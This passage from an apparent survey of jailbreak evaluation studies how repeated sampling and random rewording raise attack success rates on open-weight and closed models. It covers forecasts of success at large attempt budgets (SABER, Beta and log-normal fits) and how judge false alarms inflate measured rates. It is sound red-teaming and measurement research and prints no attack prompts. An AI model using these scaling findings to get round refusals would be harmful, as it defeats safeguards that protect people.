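Resampling without rewording the prompt can still raise success rates substantially on an open-weight model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at T = 0.8. They used a Qwen model to score how specific and convincing the replies were. By that measure, the share of requests with at least one successful reply rose from 0% with one reply each to 50% with 100.

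### How often a successful prompt works again

Hughes and colleagues also took prompts that had produced a harmful reply and sent each one 100 more times. They report that at T = 1, such a prompt produced another harmful reply about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text alone, the average across six models, all closed, was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

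This repeat rate describes wordings that had already succeeded, so it overstates how well a typical wording works. In the example with two kinds of wording, the repeat rate is 20% even though the average success rate is 10%. The gap between the two rates reflects how much the wordings differ in their success rates.

On Gemini 1.5 Pro, at most 30% of the successful requests had succeeded within 100 attempts, so most of them probably had an average $p$ of around 1% or less. Yet the wordings that worked did so again 15% of the time. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness and does not discover reliable harmful patterns. Most repeats do fail, which supports their conclusion, but a successful wording is also much more likely to work than an average one.

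Milder rewording also matters on newer and larger open-weight models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated harmful requests with paraphrases of them in 44 languages. Paraphrases raised the success rate from 9.3% to 11.2% on Olmo 3.1 32B and from 5.1% to 6.1% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS 20B, both rates were at or below 0.5%. These averages combine changes in both directions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the paraphrases did better in 2,961 combinations of request and language and worse in 1,727, although some of these differences must be due to chance.

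### Open-weight models with 25 attempts

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, compared rewording with plain resampling on open-weight models, using 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Their rewordings either inserted a random string into the request or randomly edited, inserted or deleted about 5% of its characters. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts, averaged over the three kinds of character change. Greedy decoding gives the same reply to the original wording every time, so that column shows a single attempt.

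| Model | Greedy, original | Greedy, reworded | T = 1, original | T = 1, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 15% | 38% | 26% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 46% | 45% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 28% | 34% | 28% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 75% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 91% | 92% | 95% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 69% | 87% | 78% |
| Zephyr 7B | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

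Under greedy decoding, rewording raised the success rate on every model, but there it competed with a single reply. Once the original also got 25 random replies, the advantage shrank or disappeared. Character changes did better than plain resampling on seven of the eight models at T = 0.7, but on only five at T = 1. Inserting a random string did worse than plain resampling on all eight at T = 1, so it must have lowered the success probability for many requests. (One caption in the paper labels the results for the original wording as single attempts, but the description of the method specifies 25 replies when sampling, and the large jumps from greedy decoding fit that.)

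The judge may be biased towards rewording in this table. Among requests for which people found no successful reply, it still flagged at least one reply for 16 to 20% of those with character changes, compared with 2.4% of those without rewording. To compensate, Vega and colleagues also calculated rates that require two or three flagged replies for a request with character changes, but still only one for the original. By these rates, character changes had a lower average than plain resampling on six of the eight models at T = 1. The stricter requirement puts rewording at a disadvantage, however, because a reworded request with only one real success no longer counts. The fair result probably lies between the two sets of rates, so neither method is generally better on these models.

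### Temperature when the wording varies

Under greedy decoding, each wording ideally gives only one reply, so $M$ drops out of the formula. $N$ still matters because another wording may succeed. When Hughes and colleagues repeatedly re-sent their successful prompts at T = 0, most either consistently worked or consistently failed, as expected.

This is why rewording remains effective at T = 0. With 10,000 reworded attempts, Hughes and colleagues found that text success rates were lower at T = 0 than at T = 1 by between 0.7 percentage points, on Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both closed models. The gap on Claude is small partly because, over so many attempts, even a large difference in the chance per attempt can disappear, and its success rate at T = 1 was already 92%. Gemini reached only 50% at T = 1, which leaves more room for a difference to show.

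The open-weight results follow the same pattern with far fewer attempts. In Vega and colleagues' tests, switching from greedy decoding to T = 1 changed success rates by no more than 10 points on any model when the prompts had character changes. With the original wording, the switch raised success rates by 11 to 46 points, largely because sampling gave 25 distinct replies instead of one.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

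Greedy replies to an unchanged prompt can differ between runs because computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A graphics processor adds many numbers for every token, in an order that depends on the hardware and on the batch, the group of prompts it processes together. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

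Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this on mathematics and programming tests. They ran four open-weight models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. At one point where two replies diverged, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%. With the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, it was 0.25 points or less.

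Hydari and Iqbal describe an argument from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that a user's results on a shared server can vary even if the calculation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, because other people's requests change the batch. According to the company's post, which Willison (2025) quotes, this variation in load is the main reason results vary, and it also affects servers that don't use graphics processors.

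Rounding can only swap tokens that are almost tied, so it probably has little effect on refusals when the model gives refusal a much higher probability than compliance. This fits the flat curves that Hughes and colleagues got from plain resampling at T = 0 for every model they tested except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larsen also attributes at least nine of the 81 changed labels on Qwen 2.5 7B at T = 0 to the judge alone.

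Greedy replies that differ because of rounding are also not independent draws. Someone who runs the same batch repeatedly on the same machine may get the same text 500 times, while a busy server may return several different ones. The success rate after 500 greedy attempts therefore depends partly on how the server groups its requests, as well as on the temperature setting.

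## Predicting large budgets from small samples

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests can take 1.59 million replies, so testers often make about 100 attempts per request and try to predict the success rate at larger budgets. This is difficult because the requests that determine that rate are often the ones that never succeed in a small sample.

If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the 95% upper bound on its $p$ is about 3%. This is the value at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving $(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$. The failures are therefore compatible with any $p$ from 0, where the request would never succeed, to about 3%, where it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. A request with $p = 0.3\%$ has a 74% chance of failing all 100 attempts but a 95% chance of succeeding within 1,000.

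After $n$ failures and no success, the 95% upper confidence bound on a request's per-attempt success probability $p$ is roughly $3/n$. To show with 95% confidence that a request has less than a 5% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row. A small sample therefore can't show this for any single request. It can support a forecast for the whole prompt set, because results across requests are evidence of how $p$ is distributed, but only if the tester assumes a shape for that distribution.

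### Requests with no recorded success

The simplest estimate of $p$ for a request with no success in 100 attempts is the observed rate, 0. This tends to make predictions for large $N$ too low, because the predicted success rate can never exceed the share of requests that have already succeeded. Dropping these requests tends to make predictions too high, because the average then covers only requests that succeeded at least once in the sample.

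It is better to keep the request as a censored observation, meaning we know only that its first success would take more than 100 attempts. When the tester fits a distribution of $p$, the 100 straight failures count as evidence for distributions that make them likely, without fixing the request's $p$ at a particular value.

Biroli's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much the handling of requests with few or no successes can change an estimate. Each of 100 requests received 1,280 replies, and ten requests never succeeded. Only 80 requests could be fitted separately, partly because such a fit needs at least three successes. Their mean effective barrier was 2.05, which corresponds to a typical $p$ of 12.9%. A joint fit that kept all 100 requests and treated the ten without successes as censored gave a mean of 2.75, which corresponds to a typical $p$ of 6.4%.

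The gap widens at larger budgets. Under Biroli's log-normal law, the joint fit predicts a failure rate of about 1.5% after 1,000 attempts, while the fit to the 80 easier requests predicts about 0.06%.

### Extending a straight line

Hughes and colleagues, who tested mostly closed models, made their forecasts by extending the straight line they had fitted to $-\ln(\text{ASR@}N)$ on log-log axes. They resampled their records into 100 curves of up to 1,000 attempts, fitted a line to each curve, extended it to 10,000 attempts and averaged the predictions. For text, the predictions missed the final success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For 7,200 attempts with images and audio, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

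The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, as we would expect if stopping at the first success made the fitted slopes too shallow. The test may also have been easier than it appears. If Hughes and colleagues resampled the short curves from full records, as they did for their main results, a request that first succeeded on attempt 5,000 would still have counted as a success in about a fifth of the curves that ended at 1,000.

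Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several statistical problems with fitting a line to such curves. All the points come from the same records, so their errors are correlated. The points also differ greatly in precision, but ordinary regression gives them equal weight. For one request with $p = 0.01$ and a record of 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the estimate of ASR@1 and 48 points for the estimate of ASR@100.

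The slope measured at a small budget may also be wrong for larger ones. For example, the failure rate might be the sum of two power laws, a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. A line fitted to the early part of the curve would have roughly the slope of the large term, but the small term eventually determines the failure rate. A forecast from the early data would then overestimate the attacker's success.

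In Kazdan and colleagues' experiments, the straight-line forecasts did badly and often exceeded 100%. But this result doesn't apply directly to Hughes and colleagues' method. Kazdan and colleagues' regression formula fits a line to $\ln(\text{ASR@}N)$, and the forecast exceeds 100% wherever that line rises above zero. Hughes and colleagues took another logarithm, so their formula keeps the predicted success rate below 100% at every budget.

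### Fitting the distribution of p

Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of $p$ and calculate the curve from it. They count the successes for each request, divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and count the requests whose observed success rate falls in each. Requests with no successes go into the lowest interval, which runs from 0 to one divided by the number of attempts, so they still affect the fit even though their exact values of $p$ are unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues then choose the distribution that makes these counts most likely. They used Beta and similar distributions with an adjustable maximum, since the largest $p$ in their data was often only 0.01 or 0.1.

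They compared this method with the straight-line fit on artificial data with a known power law. Their method's relative error in the exponent $b$ was about ten times smaller. The true exponent is unknown for the real jailbreak records, so they could only check whether the two methods gave similar answers with all the data. The answers were similar, though less so than on mathematics problems. The advantage with small samples is therefore established only for artificial data.

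Kazdan and colleagues adapted the method to predict success rates at large budgets and found that its predictions were consistently too low, because the fit puts too much weight on very small values of $p$. They replaced the intervals with a likelihood that uses the exact number of successes and attempts for each request. This also lets the number of attempts vary between requests, so they gave each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Little of the budget then goes to requests that have already succeeded repeatedly, which provide almost no information about the tail.

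In one simulation, 64 problems had values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 256 attempts in total. When the attempts were divided equally among the problems, the root-mean-square error was about 17 percentage points for the interval method and 0.4 for the new likelihood. But an even spread is a special case of the Beta distribution that Kazdan and colleagues were fitting, so the assumed shape matched the simulated problems exactly.

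Kazdan and colleagues' test on jailbreak data is harder to interpret because it isn't clear what they compared their forecasts with. They describe counts of successes in 10,000 attempts at AdvBench requests, but they credit the data to Hughes and colleagues, who used HarmBench and normally stopped at the first success. Records that end there don't show how many of 10,000 attempts would have succeeded.

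### SABER, step by step

Feng and colleagues use the same likelihood in SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk), a method for estimating jailbreak risk. They tested it on records in which sampling continued after the first success.

The tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes, $k_i$ for request $i$. SABER assumes that the values of $p$ follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of $k_i$ successes is then the ordinary binomial probability averaged over this distribution:

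$$P(k_i) = \binom{n}{k_i}\frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\;n-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B(x,y) = \Gamma(x)\Gamma(y)/\Gamma(x+y)$ is the beta function. For a request with no successes, the formula gives the failure rate at $n$ that the Beta distribution implies, so these requests enter the fit as censored observations without special treatment.

A computer then finds the α and β that make the product of these probabilities over all requests as large as possible. For large $N$, the success rate follows from the two fitted values:

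$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, as in Feng and colleagues' simulation, the constant in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ is 1.69. The law gives success rates of 73% at 100 attempts and 89% at 1,000, within half a percentage point of the exact Beta results. At one attempt, it gives an impossible −69%, while the exact rate is 9%.

Feng and colleagues got their best results in most cases from a version that takes only α from the fit and starts from the success rate measured at $n$:

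$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This anchored estimator avoids errors in the constant because the curve passes through the measured point. In the example, all 100 attempts fail for 26.4% of requests. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies this failure rate by $0.1^{0.4}$, or 0.398, so the predicted failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 10.5% and the predicted success rate is 89.5%. The exact success rate is 89.4%.

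A moderate error in α hardly affects this forecast. With α = 0.3 the prediction would be 86.8%, and with α = 0.5 it would be 91.7%. The number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate is far more sensitive to α. Solving the anchored formula for a 95% success rate gives about 6,400 attempts with α = 0.4, but 26,000 with α = 0.3 and 2,800 with α = 0.5.

Feng and colleagues also derive a confidence interval from the uncertainty in α. The interval assumes that the measured ASR@$n$ is exact and that the Beta distribution is correct, so it understates the real uncertainty.

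### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues attacked open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and closed GPT-4.1-mini with random character changes and with two language models trained to write jailbreak prompts. They used the 159 HarmBench requests at T = 1, and the two judges were HarmBench's classifier and a prompted GPT-4.1-mini. They made 10,000 attempts per request in every combination so that they could compare forecasts from random samples of 100 attempts with an accurate ASR@1,000.

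The anchored estimator's predictions differed from the measured ASR@1,000 by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the detailed results average 1.66.) The table shows results for the two models separately.

| Model | Average error, SABER | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (open-weight) | 1.2 points | 12.0 points |
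| GPT-4.1-mini (closed) | 2.2 points | 12.1 points |

The baseline is weak because it uses the observed rates, so it treats every request with no success in the sample as unbreakable. The open-weight average also includes two easy cases, where one of the trained attacks succeeded on nearly every request to Llama and there was little left to predict. Without those two cases, the average errors on Llama are 1.6 points for SABER and 17.6 for the baseline.

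An error of one or two points can still be large relative to the share of requests that remain unbroken. In one of the Llama cases, SABER predicted a success rate of 96.4% and the measured rate was 98.7%, so the predicted failure rate (3.6%) was nearly three times the true one (1.3%). SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, so a developer who relies on it will usually underestimate the risk. Feng and colleagues list this bias as an open problem.

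The rising exponent that Biroli measured is a possible explanation, since a forecast with a fixed exponent would underestimate how fast the failure rate falls. Feng and colleagues' statistical checks supported the Beta distribution in nine of 12 combinations. Both clear failures were on Llama, where unusually many requests had a $p$ near 0 or 1.

Accuracy depends on the number of requests as well as the number of attempts at each. In calculations with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench doesn't have that many requests, so they recommend using all of them and making as many attempts at each as the budget allows. With 100 attempts per request, cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

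### From 100 to 10,000 attempts

SABER's main test extends the budget tenfold. Biroli tried a hundredfold extension on the two tuned Qwen models, fitting the log-normal law to 100 disturbances of each request and then predicting the failure rate in a separate run with 10,000. The table shows the typical factor by which each law's predictions were off from the measured failure rate beyond 100 attempts, where 1 is a perfect forecast.

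| Model | Judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The log-normal law was the most accurate in every row. On the 3B model under Granite, it and the Beta law were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only after the failure rate fell below 0.1%. On the 7B model they diverged within a few hundred attempts. A Beta distribution can therefore be accurate when extrapolated tenfold and still fail at larger budgets, so SABER's good results at 1,000 attempts are compatible with Biroli's.

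However, Biroli's fit used 30,000 replies per request (300 to each of the 100 disturbances) to predict the outcome of only 10,000 attempts. A sample that large reveals values of $p$ far too small to show up in 100 attempts. The test is good evidence for the log-normal shape, but it doesn't show that 100 replies per request are enough to estimate the mean and spread accurately.

Biroli also fitted the laws to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half. Under HarmBench's classifier, predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 for the log-normal law and 1.4 to 1.6 for the Beta law. For the 3B model under Granite, the factors rose to about 3 and 4, because one or two very resistant requests dominated the tail of each half, and a law fitted to other requests can't predict exactly how resistant those requests will be.

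Biroli also fitted the three laws to 200 HarmBench requests at up to 50 attempts and tested them on 1,950 other attempts. With Granite as the classifier, the log-normal law again did best. With HarmBench's stricter classifier, all three laws predicted the failure rate to within about 10%, so the data couldn't distinguish them. In that test run, 86 of the requests never succeeded, so the curve had not yet reached the region where the laws differ.

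### Forecasting from the most vulnerable prompts

The methods described so far predict how many requests will still be unbroken, which depends on the smallest values of $p$. A developer may instead want to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be when users send a million different ones, which depends on the largest values. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

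They start with a few hundred prompts from some source and estimate the probability $p$ that each one produces a given harmful output. They keep the ten highest values and plot the logarithm of each prompt's rank, as a fraction of all prompts, against $-\ln(-\ln p)$. A result from extreme value theory, the study of maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line gives the value $p_n$ that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

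$$-\ln p_n \approx c\,n^{-d}$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ come from the fitted line. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has $p = 10^{-5}$ and the top prompt in 1,000 has $p = 10^{-4}$. The magnitude of $\log p$ has shrunk by a fifth, and under the formula it shrinks by another fifth with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The predicted value of $p$ is then 0.06% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 0.3% for the top prompt in 100,000.

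Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that assumed a log-normal distribution.

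For that baseline, Jones and colleagues assumed that $-\ln p$ is log-normal, whereas in Biroli's law $p$ itself is log-normal. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they examine opposite ends of the distribution.

In most of these tests, the harmful output was one particular sentence, whose probability Jones and colleagues could calculate from the model's token probabilities. Anyone can do this with open weights, and it works even for probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. But it covers only one wording of a harmful answer, and a model can give the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and looked for a telltale word in each. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because Jones and colleagues were predicting much larger probabilities.

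The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks this assumption. Jones and colleagues did not test open-weight models, so it is unknown how accurate these forecasts are for such models.

### When a forecast stops applying

A fitted curve applies to one combination of prompt set, model version, attack and judge, and changing any of them requires a new fit. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone, Feng and colleagues' estimates of α range from 0.51 to 1.44, depending on the attack and the judge. With random character changes, α was 0.81 under HarmBench's classifier and 0.54 under GPT-4.1-mini. Ten times as many attempts would therefore divide the failure rate by 6.5 under the first judge and by 3.5 under the second. The fit also includes any responses that the judge wrongly marked as successful jailbreaks, so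 the forecast extrapolates from those errors as well as from the real successes.

The Beta and log-normal laws both imply that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests have $p = 0$, but the tester has to estimate their share from the requests that remain unbroken. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the problems had $p = 0.3$ and half were impossible. When they spread the attempts evenly, their Beta forecast for 1,000 attempts was too high and improved slowly as the sample grew. It improved much faster when most of the attempts went to the unsolved problems.

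A law that fits all the available data can still be wrong at larger numbers of attempts. For example, if the failure rate is 10% at 1,000 attempts and the local exponent there is 0.5, a fixed power law predicts a failure rate of 1% at 100,000 attempts. If the exponent instead rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in $N$, about as fast as Biroli measured on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the failure rate would be 0.3%. On a list of 159 requests, the fixed law would leave one or two requests unbroken and the rising exponent probably none, so even a full run of 100,000 attempts on that list might not show which law was right.

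## How judge errors grow with the number of attempts

All the curves and forecasts so far are based on replies that a judge flagged as harmful, including any it flagged by mistake. A judge that is accurate enough for one reply per request may be too inaccurate for a thousand. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless replies. With one attempt per request, the measured success rate is 1%. With 100 attempts, it is 63%, because $1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The table shows the success rates a tester would measure on this model.

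| Harmless replies flagged | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that really complied on 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of attempts would produce the same curves, so readers can't detect the mistake from their shape. The measured rate would stay below 5% at 10,000 attempts only if the judge flagged at most one harmless reply in about 195,000.

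### False alarms and misses

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. For a single attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\text{measured ASR@1} = \text{TPR}\times\text{true ASR@1} + \text{FPR}\times(1-\text{true ASR@1})$$

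The same reasoning gives the chance $r$ that the judge flags one attempt at a request with per-attempt success probability $p$. If the judge's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the measured rate after $N$ attempts follows:

$$r = \text{TPR}\,p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p), \qquad \text{measured ASR@}N = 1-(1-r)^N$$

As before, the tester has to apply this to each request and then average.

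Missed harmful replies have a limited effect at large budgets. Without false alarms, $r$ is TPR times $p$, so a judge that catches half of the harmful replies roughly doubles the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. False alarms, however, set a minimum for $r$, however small $p$ is. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, the true and measured ASR@100 are both 63% on a request with $p = 1\%$, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. On a request with $p = 0.01\%$, the true rate is 1% and the measured rate is 10%. False alarms distort the results most on resistant requests, which determine the curve at the largest budgets.

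In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster. In one of Biroli's experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, about 1% of the random disturbances pushed the model into an abnormal internal state. Granite Guardian flagged 65% of the resulting replies, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.4%. If false alarms cluster on a few requests, the measured ASR@N is lower than an estimate based on the average FPR, because repeated flags on one request count only once. But those few requests then appear jailbroken after very few attempts.

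### Safety gaps that come from the judge

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply on half of all attempts, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The expected success rates based on the judge's labels are 60% for one model and 46% for the other. The formula gives these figures when the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because the balance between misses and false alarms also affects the measured success rate.

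With many attempts, much smaller differences can have the same effect. If neither of two models ever complies, but the judge flags 0.1% of harmless replies from one and 0.5% from the other, their measured ASR@100 will be 10% and 39%. False alarms can also hide a real gap, as in this example with a TPR of 90% on both models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True per-attempt success probability | 0.2% | 0.02% |
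| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| True ASR@100 | 18% | 2% |
| Measured ASR@100 | 24% | 24% |

The judge correctly labels more than 99% of the replies from both models, but the measured success rates do not show the ninefold difference between the true rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect several real cases of uneven judge errors. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook the characteristic safe responses of Claude 2.1, a closed Anthropic model, for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The judge that Huang and colleagues trained flagged replies containing only special tokens, until they filtered those replies out. Attacks that add nonsensical text may provoke odd replies that judges misread, so error rates can differ between attacks as well as between models.

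### Biroli's audit of 500 replies

The blind reading that revealed Granite's false alarms on the hardest requests was part of a larger audit. Biroli read 500 replies from the run of 10,000 attempts per request on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, counting a reply as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even partially or in degraded form. Biroli set aside 37 unclear cases and weighted the rest to represent all four million replies in the run. The table combines the audit with each judging method's results for this model. The last column counts a reply only if both judges flagged it.

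| | Granite Guardian | HarmBench classifier | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Flagged replies that were harmful | 14% | 79% | 88% |
| Typical p | 4.6% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Attempts for a 50% chance on a typical request | 15 | 475 | 1,331 |
| Requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts (of 400) | 0 | 5 | 39 |

The curve kept its general shape, with a rising exponent and a log-normal tail, when the judge changed, as the earlier forecasts showed. Estimates of how many attempts a jailbreak takes depended on the judge, and the estimate for a typical request rose about 30-fold from the first judge to the second. Differences between topics on the HarmBench requests were clear under Granite but not statistically significant under the two stricter standards.

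Changing the judge also changed which of two models looked safer under the noise Biroli used. With Granite, the typical $p$ was 4.6% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 1.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the larger model looked safer. With HarmBench's classifier, the same replies gave 0.15% and 0.23%, so the smaller model looked safer. Biroli audited only the smaller model, so it is unclear which order is right.

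The stricter judge, HarmBench's classifier, missed more harmful replies than Granite did. Of the harmful replies that at least one judge flagged, it caught 30% and Granite caught 85%. Biroli also found three harmful replies, or about 3%, in a sample of 96 that both judges had passed. Both judges passed 3.8 million of the four million replies, so at that rate the group would contain about 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 among the flagged replies. On these figures, the true positive rate, the share of all harmful replies that a judge flags, is about 17% for Granite and 6% for HarmBench's classifier. Because both estimates depend on just three replies, the 95% interval for the harmful share of passed replies runs from 1% to 9%, and the true positive rates could easily be twice as high or less than half as high.

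### How much one flag is worth

In a larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The replies came from five attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, and the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of them as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but reverses the percentages. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also reports that the lowest harm scores were the most common. That would mean only about 22% of the flags were right.

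Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these replies and found them only slightly better than chance. One judge had already flagged every reply in the selection, so it contained none of the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and the accuracy measured on it can't be generalized to all replies. The result still shows that a second automatic judge is little help in separating correct flags from false ones, which a test with thousands of attempts requires.

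In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This works if each request counted as broken has only one flagged reply, as when sampling stops at the first flag. More flags raise the chance that at least one is correct. At a precision of 54%, that chance is 54% with one flag, 90% with three and 98% with five, if the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged replies per request.

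Beyer and colleagues made this allowance for multiple flags and reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated sampling. Two people read 400 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The precision was 59% for single greedy replies, and 54% for runs in which the judge had flagged only one of many replies. For GCG's optimised text on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction lowered ASR@50 only from 65% to 62%, because most successful runs had several flags, while the one-shot rate fell from 32% to 25%. (The corrected one-shot rates in the paper imply a precision of about 79%. With the stated 59%, this one would be 19%.)

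The two papers disagree partly because they examined different situations. A strong optimised prompt that succeeds on many of 50 replies provides plenty of evidence of success, whereas a resistant request may get one doubtful flag in thousands of attempts. Extra flags add less evidence if the judge repeats the same mistake on one request. Biroli's results suggest that a judge can do this, since nearly all of Granite's flags on the 20 hardest requests were wrong, even though each request had about 145 flags.

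### Manual review and false plateaus

Before reading the flagged replies by hand, Hughes and colleagues used automatic filters to discard flags that fitted a known pattern of error. To stay flagged, a reply had to be longer than 50 words and differ from the request by more than eight words. It also could not contain certain phrases typical of a model trying to decode the scrambled request instead of answering it. Sampling on a request stopped at the first flag that passed these filters.

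The false plateau on Llama 3 arose because sampling stopped once the judge flagged a response. If the researchers then rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even with most of its attempts unused. Hughes and colleagues give the same explanation for Claude 3 Opus and suggest resuming sampling where it stopped. On a list of 159 requests, each such case lowers the highest possible success rate by 0.6 percentage points.

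The problem is worst on resistant requests, where the judge's first flag is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a judge flags 90% of successful attempts and 0.05% of failed ones. If a request succeeds on 1% of attempts, the first flag is right 95% of the time. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, the first flag is right only 15% of the time. The second request has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts, but if sampling stops at the first flag, its success rate after human review cannot exceed 15%. The reviewed curve therefore flattens at large budgets even if the true success rate keeps rising.

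### Requiring every verdict to agree

A judge that is itself a language model may also draw its verdict at random, so the same reply can pass once and fail the next time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, studied this with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as judges. They ran four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their measure, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a success only if all $k$ verdicts are harmful:

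$$\text{CAS} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if verdict $j$ is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, so a single 0 makes the product 0. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, depending on the attack, model and judge. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

The judge's temperature had an even larger effect. At temperature 0, all ten verdicts agreed and $k$ made no difference. At temperature 1, the success rate was 15 to 54 points lower when all ten verdicts had to agree. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that spreads a request over several turns. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an inflation of the one-shot rate, but its detailed results show this fall instead. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the paper mentions an evaluation set of only ten prompts, on which one changed outcome moves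 the rate by ten points.

The rule causes much of this fall. If a judge flags a truly harmful reply 90% of the time, that reply has only a 35% chance of being flagged in all ten verdicts. The rule eliminates most random false alarms but also rejects many real successes. A majority vote over nine verdicts would keep 99.9% of these harmful replies. If the judge flags a harmless reply 10% of the time, a majority vote would accept it as harmful in only about one case in a thousand.

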